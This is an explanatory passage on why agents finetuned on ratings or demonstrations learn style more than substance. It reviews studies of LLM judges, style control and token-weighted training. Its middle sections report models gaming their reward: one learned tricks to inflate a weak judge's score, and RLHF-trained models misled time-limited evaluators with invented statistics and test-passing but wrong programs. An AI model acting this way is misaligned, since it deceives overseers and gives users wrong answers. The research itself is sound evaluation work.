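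Of the 16 traits, brevity changed the most during training. On tests of emotional intelligence, the larger models scored about the same as before and some of the smaller ones improved, so this training doesn't have to damage other abilities. But the study didn't measure whether the doctors found out what they needed to know. A refund agent trained on the same score might learn to leave out the date the money will arrive, because shorter replies score higher.

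### When the judge's score rises and the replies get worse

HAL's gain at least showed up when people did the judging, but in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) report one that didn't. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the next line of everyday conversations. In one approach, a judge rewarded the model for matching the meaning and information of the line a person had actually written. The other approach used no judge and trained the model to make the real line more probable, which in its simplest form is supervised finetuning. They tried each approach with and without letting the model reason before replying. Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

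| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | How often people preferred the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | never |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | never |
| Supervised finetuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log-probability closer to zero means that the model gave the real reply a higher probability. If these are averages per token, supervised finetuning cut perplexity from about 35 to 6, and training on the judge's score raised it to about 81, or to about 27,000 with reasoning. Yet the judge's score climbed throughout training, to roughly 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The model had learned to raise its score by writing long, overly accommodating replies, repeating the other speaker's last line, or putting several alternative replies in parentheses.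 When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, others appeared.

The judge, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B, was weak. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training, so a better judge might have given a better result. But a better judge wouldn't necessarily judge style well. The researchers considered rewarding style too, but dropped the idea because even Claude's style scores correlated at only 0.35 with people's.

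Supervised finetuning made this model's replies more natural by both perplexity and blind comparison, and people preferred them to the real ones almost half the time. Some of those replies were still wrong for the conversation. When one speaker said their cat had run away and they still hoped she would come back, the finetuned model replied, "Do you know where she went?" The speaker had already answered that, just as Dana had already given her order number.

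## Why raters mistake natural dialogue for competence

Anyone reading the conversation about the runaway cat can spot the mistake, because the speaker's answer is a few lines earlier. Most of a refund agent's mistakes are harder to spot. If it tells a customer that faulty toasters can be refunded for up to six months, the sentence sounds fine, and only a reader who knows the shop's rules will notice that the limit is a year.

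Readers take in the wording of a reply at once, but checking its substance takes expertise, time to look things up, or access to the outcome. A rater who has none of these still has to enter a score. Access alone can make a large difference. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users withdrew about half of their mistaken "complete" verdicts once they saw the state of the website.

Judging competence by wording works fairly well with people. A clerk who explains the refund rules clearly and without hesitating has usually handled many refunds, so her manner is decent evidence that she knows the rules. The same manner is much weaker evidence in a finetuned agent, because training can teach the agent her way of explaining a rule without teaching it the rule itself.

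### ELIZA and Dr. Fox

The mistake is older than language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by spotting keywords and rearranging the user's sentences. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user wrote that they needed some help, ELIZA might ask what it would mean to them if they got some help. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant, so the program needed no knowledge of the world. He reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human.

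In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tried something similar with a human speaker. They introduced an actor as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the training of doctors. They had coached him to be warm and funny while contradicting himself and using invented words. His audiences, 55 educators and mental health professionals in all, mostly rated the lecture favourably.

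The experiment had no comparison lecture with proper content, so it couldn't measure how much difference content would have made. Later experiments varied content and delivery separately, and found that an expressive delivery raised ratings even when the lecture had little content. However, when Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed students the original film in 2014, the students liked the lecture but didn't think they had learned much from it.

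### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023 several groups were finetuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some said their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They finetuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

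The researchers also measured how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style and how many questions they answered correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Measure | Before finetuning | After finetuning | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Wrote a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Had an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
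| Answered factual questions correctly (13-billion-parameter model) | 20% | 15% | 31% |

In the first two rows, the ChatGPT column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, since ChatGPT doesn't always format an answer the same way. The models' tone reached ChatGPT's level after only 20 million tokens. Their accuracy on the benchmarks, which also covered coding and general knowledge, stayed flat or fell, even with more training data.

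ChatGPT and the finetuned model were both asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the finetuned model's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who had never studied reinforcement learning would have had no way to tell which was more accurate.

The finetuned models did deserve better ratings than the original models, because they stayed on task while the originals often failed to follow instructions. The ratings and the benchmarks also covered different questions. The researchers left coding prompts out of the comparison because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably. So some of the disagreement comes from what each method tested, rather than from raters being taken in by style.

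Copying a narrow skill worked much better. When the researchers finetuned the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 short factual questions and ChatGPT's answers, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 20% to 27%, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. The training answers were a few words long ("Frank Sinatra", "1988"), so they had hardly any style for the model to copy.

The title of Gudibande and colleagues' paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, has not held up well as a general verdict on imitation, though their finding about raters has held up better. In January 2025 DeepSeek finetuned small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model, and the small models became far better at competition mathematics. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared many published finetuning methods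 and found that more examples and more varied prompts best predicted gains on tests with known answers. Both results fit Gudibande and colleagues' own caveat that broad imitation would need far more data, and more diverse data, than people were using.

### When approval becomes the training signal

The crowd workers' mistakes affected only a set of published scores. But if a developer trains a model on ratings, the model can learn to cause such mistakes.

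Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models against automatic stand-ins for human ratings. One stand-in had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Another had learned from people's judgments of arguments about similar passages.

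People then judged whether the outputs were correct. They had three minutes for each passage question or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and stand-in for ratings | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
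| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three. With the second stand-in, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

Lack of time was a large part of the problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One trained model backed a wrong answer with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator agreed that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

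The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

Programs can mislead raters just as wording can. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still wrong. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. Training improves whatever raters check, and in a customer service chat they mostly check how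 the messages sound.

When the researchers rewarded correctness, the models got more answers right, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the problem was what the training rewarded, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, and experts with unlimited time would have caught more of the errors. But a shop manager who skims 50 chats in a morning spends less than three minutes on each, and would probably miss errors too.

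### A trained agent and its own judge

Neither of those studies involved an agent in a conversation. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained one for SOTOPIA, an environment where two language models play characters with private goals. For example, Sam may want to persuade Mia to join a trip after she has already said no. On each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something such as showing a photo, or leave. A judge then rates each character on seven dimensions, including goal completion, scored from 0 to 10, and believability, which is how natural and in character the behaviour is.

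For training, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the situations, played both characters in the demonstrations and rated how well each reached its goal. The researchers finetuned a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, on the conversations GPT-4 had rated highly. They then had the finetuned agent produce new conversations and trained it again on the ones GPT-4 rated best. Both GPT-4 and people rated the resulting agent's goal completion on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest tasks.

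| Agent | Rating by GPT-4 | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

By GPT-4's rating, the small agent had almost caught up with its teacher. People put it nearly a full point behind. GPT-4 was more generous than people to both agents, but it overrated the trained agent by 1.42 points and the untrained one by only 0.64. This is what one would expect if the agent had partly learned to please this particular judge, since the same model chose the training data and marked the exam. (SOTOPIA-RL, a later version of the method, also relies on ratings by a language model.)

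The training did teach the agent something. People also rated its goal completion higher than before, and on the hard tasks they rated its believability 2.05 points higher and its effect on relationships 1.91 points higher, but its financial and material gains rose by only 0.09 points. The agent seems to come across much better while getting almost nothing more out of the other side, although many of the situations don't involve money, which would keep the average change small. A rater can easily find in the transcript whether Mia agreed to the trip, but choosing a score of 4 or 6 out of 10 is still a matter of impression, so the human ratings aren't outcome checks either.

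### What model judges reward

In the tests so far, language models used as raters have been quite dependent on wording, even though they can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds and know more about most subjects than a crowd worker.

Much of the evidence comes from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that people had submitted to Chatbot Arena (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). A judge compares a model's answer to each prompt with a fixed baseline model's answer. Feuer and colleagues asked judges to score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999, averaged over four judges), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

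These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdict. A judge that already preferred an answer may have given it a high style score for that reason. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the halo effect: those who like someone tend to think well of that person's unrelated qualities. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed one thing at a time. The researchers altered all of the best-scoring model's answers in one way and measured how much its score fell.

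| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes aren't equally large, since a wrong fact may alter three words while sarcasm alters every sentence. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is also a small model. Even so, most customers would prefer a rude agent that states the right refund limit to a pleasant one that gets it wrong, but this judge rated the pleasant one higher.

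People showed a similar preference in *Style Over Substance*, where Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Overall, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji proposed scoring accuracy separately instead of asking for a single overall judgment. This made the model judges better at detecting factual errors but didn't significantly help the crowd workers, perhaps because they couldn't check the facts.

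More recently, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of formatting alone. Five language models judged pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, picked the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs picked it 57% of the time on average. The human figure is rough because the sample is so small, but it is well below the figures for most of the models.

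Of the five judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 clearly preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the preference for markdown but did not remove it. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always choosing markdown), Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49. All five models now have successors, so a developer should repeat the test on the judge they use, which takes only a few dozen pairs of answers with the same content.

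Raters seem to reward whatever manner they associate with a good answer in a given setting, which isn't always natural conversation. For technical questions this is thoroughness and tidy formatting, although a heading and three bullet points would make a reply to Dana sound less like Marta. When Li, Chiang and colleagues instructed models to be "chatty", Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on Arena-Hard-Auto dropped from 78.6 to 68.2 and GPT-3.5's from 23.1 to 17.1. Asking for as much detail as possible raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5. In a Turing test the rewarded manner was slang and brevity, and for a refund it is probably warmth.

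### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In the announcement, which the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. But that version was not the one Meta released for download.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. In them, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and changed its policies. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that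 Meta had labelled this one experimental.

The downloadable model did fairly well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index of benchmark results. The experimental version's style probably explains a good part of the 30 places between the two versions. But Meta never released the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't run the same benchmarks on both to check whether it was also more capable.

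### Taking style out of the ratings

LMArena already had a partial remedy. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which estimates how much of a model's win rate comes from the look of its answers. For a comparison between answers from A and B, the formula is

logit P(A beats B) = (*β*_A − *β*_B) + *γ* · (*z*_A − *z*_B)

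The logit, or log-odds, of a probability *P* is ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which is 0 when A and B are equally likely to win. Each *β* is a model's strength, *z* lists the style features of an answer, and *γ* holds a weight for each feature. Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. A logistic regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and weights together. It can separate them because the difference in style varies. For example, sometimes A's answer is longer and sometimes B's is, so the regression can estimate how the votes shift with length.

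The first version used four features: an answer's length and how many headings, bold phrases and lists it contained. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), and then rescaled the result. Before rescaling, a 520-token answer compared with a 500-token one scores 0.02, while a 40-token answer compared with a 20-token one scores 0.33.

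Suppose raters compare the refund agent's chats from before and after finetuning and prefer the finetuned version 64% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.575. Finetuning raises the average reply from 40 tokens to 80, a relative difference of 0.33, and the exclamation marks per chat from one to three, a relative difference of 0.5. If the regression (leaving out the rescaling) gives length a weight of 0.9 and exclamation marks a weight of 0.2, style accounts for 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4 of the log-odds. That leaves 0.175, or a win rate of about 54%, so most of the finetuned agent's lead came from longer, livelier messages.

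On Chatbot Arena, length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Style control also works on model judges. On Arena-Hard-Auto, it removed the nine points that Llama 3.1 70B had gained by adding detail, after which the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

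Style control corrects only for the features on its list. The 2024 version did not include tone, so a cheerful model kept any advantage its tone gave it. In 2025 Arena added the number of emojis and a rating of tone, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick then dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Some of what misled the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues, such as a consistent argument for a wrong answer, would be very hard to turn into a feature.

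The method can also overcorrect, because better agents often write better and some style features come with substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If the finetuned refund agent's messages are longer partly because they explain when the money will arrive, customers have a good reason to prefer them. If such explanations account for 0.25 of the 0.4, the fair correction is 0.15, and the win rate should fall only to about 60%.

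On Arena-Hard-Auto, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.9 with style control when instructed to use as much markdown as possible, almost seven points below the same model without that instruction. Either the instruction made its answers worse, or style control overcorrected for style. An experiment avoids this ambiguity better than a regression. The developer can rewrite both agents' messages in the same style, without changing any facts or tool calls, and have raters compare them again. Differences in style can then no longer explain the votes.

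## What the training loss rewards when an agent copies demonstrations

Supervised finetuning needs no ratings, so a developer who trains the refund agent only on Marta's chats avoids the problem of misled raters. But copying her chats has its own bias towards wording, which comes from the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For one of Marta's replies, the loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, with the same symbols as before:

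*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ* | *c*, *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token Marta wrote. The loss on that token is 0 if *p* is 1, 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if *p* is 1/2, and 2.0 nats if *p* is about 1/7. Supervised finetuning therefore trains the agent directly on one of the measures of naturalness, but its loss does not measure task success.

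### One decision in 60 tokens

Suppose one of Marta's replies has 60 tokens. One is a decision token, which determines whether the customer gets a refund or store credit, and the other 59 are wording. Before finetuning, the model's loss is 2.0 nats on each wording token and 0.69 nats on the decision token, where it gives the two options equal probability.

| What the model has learned | Each wording token, nats | Decision token, nats | Average loss |
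|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.98 |
| Only the decision | 2.0 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Only some of the wording | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| The decision and some of the wording | 1.0 | 0 | 0.98 |

Halving the wording loss cuts the average from 1.98 to 0.99, but the agent still chooses at random whether to give the refund. If it then learned to make that decision perfectly, the average would fall only to 0.98, a change that a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

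The decision affects the loss even less if it rarely varies. Suppose 98% of Marta's chats end in a refund. A model that ignores the delivery date and always gives "refund" a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of about 0.1 nats per chat on the decision. Learning the 30-day rule would remove that 0.1, lowering the average loss by less than 0.002. Reducing the loss on a single word of Marta's greeting from 2.0 nats to 1.9 would lower the average just as much.

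The loss also doesn't depend on the consequences of a mistake. If the model gives Marta's token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 0.69 nats whether the likely alternative was "Hello" instead of "Hi" or €14 instead of €40.

The agent may still learn the decision. Training adjusts the predictions for all 60 tokens at once, so the model can improve one without giving up another. A token's effect on training depends on its gradient, the direction and strength of the push it gives the model, as well as its share of the loss. The push, measured on the model's output scores, has a strength of about 0.7 for the coin-toss decision and between 0.9 and 1.2 for each wording token. The decision contributes only about 1% of the total push, but many small pushes in the same direction can add up over 5,000 chats.

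Judging by the arithmetic, wording will usually improve first, and decisions will improve later if the training is long enough and the examples are varied enough. The wording loss also never reaches zero, because Marta could have phrased each reply in several ways, and this remaining variation continues to obscure the decision's effect on the loss. A developer can at least record the loss on decision tokens separately. In the example, that loss would stay at 0.69 while the average halved.

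### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Evidence that finetuning mostly changes wording goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which studied chat assistants, not agents. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. ("Alignment" here means turning a pretrained model into a helpful assistant.) If this is right, finetuning should need only a few examples. *LIMA* produced a good assistant with only 1,000, which paired varied questions with answers in one consistent style.

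Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a finetuned assistant answer 1,000 questions, then checked how highly the original pretrained model ranked each token of the answers, given the text before it. The assistant's token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The other 8% were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with safety disclaimers. In an answer about a dog breed, the pretrained model already favoured "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size. The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer.

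Lin and colleagues then skipped finetuning and gave pretrained models a prompt with three example answers in the style of an assistant. In their evaluation, this worked at least as well as finetuning for Mistral 7B.

For an agent, however, counting tokens has the same weakness as averaging the loss. The decision takes up less than 2% of the tokens in Marta's reply, so finetuning could reverse every refund decision the agent makes and still leave 98% of its tokens unchanged. The comparison also gave the pretrained model the assistant's own words up to that point, and a good opening can determine much of what follows.

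In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (February 2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement from finetuning was superficial. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained Llama 2 model to match the output of Llama 2's finetuned chat version. That layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, so the modified model could choose different words, but the layers that relate one part of the text to another stayed the same.

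| Test | Size of model | Pretrained | Restyled | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful, informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful, informative answers | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Restyling removed all the unsafe and toxic answers, as full finetuning had. On average it recovered 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness, so these gains were partly but not entirely superficial.

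One of the maths problems shows what restyling could and couldn't do. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The pretrained model added the three prices and answered $203. The restyled model began "To find the total cost", as the chat version did, and correctly worked out the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894. Its answer reads just as well as the chat version's, which gave the correct total of $694.

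What the last layer learned may not all be style. Writing out the steps is formatting, but it is also how the model got three multiplications right that it hadn't attempted before.

The hypothesis was hard to test partly because its terms were vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "knowledge" and "format" with the length of a program:

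*C*(*T_δ* | *θ*) = min { len(*P*) : score(*P_θ*) ≥ *δ* }

This is the length of the shortest program *P* that scores at least *δ* on task *T* when it can use the model's parameters *θ*. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the parameters. Under the hypothesis, many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photo, could be enough for strong performance on some of them. Pretrained models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, while models that had received further training needed far less.

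This version of the hypothesis is better defined, but it is no longer a claim about style. The refund rules of Marta's shop fit into a couple of hundred bytes, so an agent that learned them would gain very little information but most of the strategy.

Lambert and other critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more finetuning. But Gudibande and colleagues found that when models broadly imitated ChatGPT, their tone caught up quickly and their accuracy didn't. How much an agent learns besides style seems to depend on the task and on what the demonstrations contain.

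### A teacher's corrections and a student's surprise

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, measured the imbalance in agents that operate websites through a browser. They wanted three small open models, the students, to learn from a much stronger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At each step, an agent writes some reasoning, a plan, the number of the current plan step, a note for later and one browser action, which is the only part that affects the website.

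Each student was first finetuned on the teacher's successful runs and then attempted the tasks itself. For each failed run, the teacher found the earliest mistake and rewrote the student's steps from there on.

These corrections turned out to be very surprising to the student. Ishmam and Marino define a perplexity premium, which is the average surprise per token of the teacher's correction minus that of the student's own text at the same step:

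Π = mean(−ln *p*(teacher's tokens)) − mean(−ln *p*(student's tokens))

The teacher's corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own steps. The difference was up to tenfold in the reasoning but much smaller in the action. In ordinary finetuning, most of the loss would therefore come from the teacher's way of writing, and only a few percent from the action that fixes the mistake.

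Actions make up such a small share of the loss because they are short as well as less surprising. The final training set for one student had about 5,200 action tokens and 44,600 tokens of reasoning, plans and notes. If all these tokens were equally surprising, the actions would account for 10% of their combined loss. If the other tokens were twice as surprising on average, the actions' share would be 5.5%.

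In one run, a student had just bought some juice and had to order a cocktail mix next. It tried to click on the search box, but the current page only confirmed the last order. The teacher corrected this by going back to the shop's page, but it also replaced the student's nested plan with a flat list of eight steps. Ordinary finetuning would have trained the student on the new layout as well as the change of page.

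Ishmam and Marino's remedy, WebKD, makes three changes:

- The teacher sees three samples of the student's writing and imitates the style, while making the same decision it would have made anyway. The samples leave out the student's actions, so that the teacher copies only how it writes.
- Each sentence of reasoning gets a weight that depends on how much it raises the student's probability of taking the corrected action. To find out, they delete the sentence and measure the change. In the shopping example, the sentence that repeats the order's confirmation code gets a weight of 0.1, and the one about returning to the shop's page gets 0.9. Action tokens always get 1.
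- A penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to what it would have written before. The penalty has almost no effect on actions, so these can change freely.

The table shows success rates on 103 test tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Copying the teacher's actions only | 9.7% | 12.3% | 19.4% |
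| Copying the teacher's full responses | 29.8% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Best other method tested | 30.4% | 26.5% | 34.3% |
| WebKD | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

WebKD beat the best alternative by 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points. Outcome training came second for both Qwen models. The teacher succeeded about 71% of the time, still well above the students. On live websites, every method scored below 8%.

The effect of style is clearest in a comparison on the 4B Qwen model. The student succeeded 33.0% of the time when the teacher wrote its corrections in its own style, compared with 41.1% when the teacher imitated the student. The sentence weights made a smaller difference, with the student reaching 37.4% when they were equal. When the student reworded the corrections itself, it succeeded only 25.9% of the time, probably because it garbled some of the reasoning. The choice of teacher also mattered, as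 the student reached only 33.3% when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the corrections.

WebKD changed how the agents behaved on the websites, not just how they sounded. This matters because a language model judged whether each task was done, and it might have favoured agents that only sounded better. The 4B model almost stopped scrolling needlessly and got stuck in a loop in only 9% of runs. It reached the right page in 202 of 309 runs, compared with at most 143 for any other method. Copying the teacher for longer didn't help. The 9B model stayed at around 25% however many times it went through the demonstrations.

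The table also suggests that the non-action text, such as notes and plans, contains information the agent needs as well as the teacher's style. Students that copied only the actions did much worse than those that copied full responses, 9.7% against 29.8% for the 4B model. The software shows these agents only the latest web page, so they lose a price or a confirmation code from an earlier page unless they have written it down.

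### Giving the decisions more weight

Ordinary finetuning counts every token equally, so an obvious fix is to count some tokens more, but it is hard to choose which ones. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, first tried an existing method that gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely. After this training, a small coding agent solved 40 of 89 software problems, down from 54 before. The likely tokens were mostly filler and fixed formatting, while the unlikely ones were a mixture of stylistic quirks and important decisions, so likelihood alone can't separate style from strategy.

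Their own method, PG-SFT, weights whole turns. The original model reads each turn of a demonstration twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the action the turn leads to. The weight is the share of the missing probability that the hint supplies:

*α* = Σ max(*sₜ* − *bₜ*, 0) / Σ (1 − *bₜ*)

Here *bₜ* is the probability of token *t* without the hint and *sₜ* is its probability with it. Suppose a turn has two tokens, and the hint raises their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.4. The gains total 0.5 out of a possible 1.2, so *α* is about 0.42. Each token's training target then closes 42% of the gap between its original probability and 1. For the first token, the target is 0.71, compared with 1 in ordinary finetuning.

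If Marta writes "Let me look up order 4471" and looks it up, knowing the action makes her words easy to predict, so the turn gets a high weight. If she tells a customer about her own leaky kettle before looking up the order, knowing the action does little to help predict the story, so the weight is low. PG-SFT applies the same weight to every token in a turn, so it cannot weight the decision in a turn differently from the wording.

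Li and colleagues trained two small models on recorded runs of coding agents. They tested the models on software problems similar to the training data, and on science questions, tool use and general programming to check whether the models had lost abilities in those areas. A software problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and training | Software problems (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Programming (of 120) |
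|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Equal weights of 0.35 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 18 | 131 | 102 | 92 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 31 | 127 | 48 | 82 |
| PG-SFT | 27 | 131 | 110 | 85 |

On the software problems, PG-SFT matched ordinary finetuning with one model and fell four short with the other. It mostly avoided the damage ordinary finetuning did elsewhere, such as the drop from 102 to 48 in tool use. This suggests that much of what ordinary finetuning changed wasn't needed for the task.

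The row with equal weights is a control. It applies PG-SFT's average weight to every turn, and the model solved nine fewer software problems than PG-SFT. So it mattered which turns got the weight, not only that training was gentler. But the equal-weight model did better than PG-SFT at programming, and with so few training runs, differences of this size could partly be luck.

Another option is to raise the weight of the action directly. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, trained an agent that decides, for each question it receives, whether to answer straight away, train itself further with one of five methods, or reuse something it has already learned. Their supervised loss has separate weights for the reasoning *z* and the action *a* that follows it:

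*L* = −[*ω_z* ln *p*(*z*) + *ω_a* ln *p*(*a*)]

One comparison kept the reasoning weight at 1 and set the action weight to either 1 or 4. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. The agent's average score was 0.464 with an action weight of 1 and 0.510 with a weight of 4, and the share of invalid actions was 4.08% and 1.72%, respectively. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the gain is larger than the variation between runs.

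Invalid actions are commands that the software can't read, so some of the improvement may come from learning the right format rather than choosing better actions. That still counts as substance, because the software can't issue a refund if it can't read the command. Like WebKD, the method also trained the agent on reasoning in its own style. The untrained model wrote this reasoning with the help of hints about the right action, and Lu and Kankanhalli later removed the hints.

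A weight of 4 would have much less effect on Marta's reply, raising the decision's share of the loss from 0.6% to 2.3%. The weight would have to be about 170 for the decision to count as much as all the wording, and at that level a few odd decisions by Marta could badly distort the training.

### Training only on the actions

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (November 2026), Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan went further and left the reasoning out of the loss. They started with NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model that was already competent at programming. Its failures often came from small missteps, such as repeating a command that hadn't worked or declaring a task finished too early.

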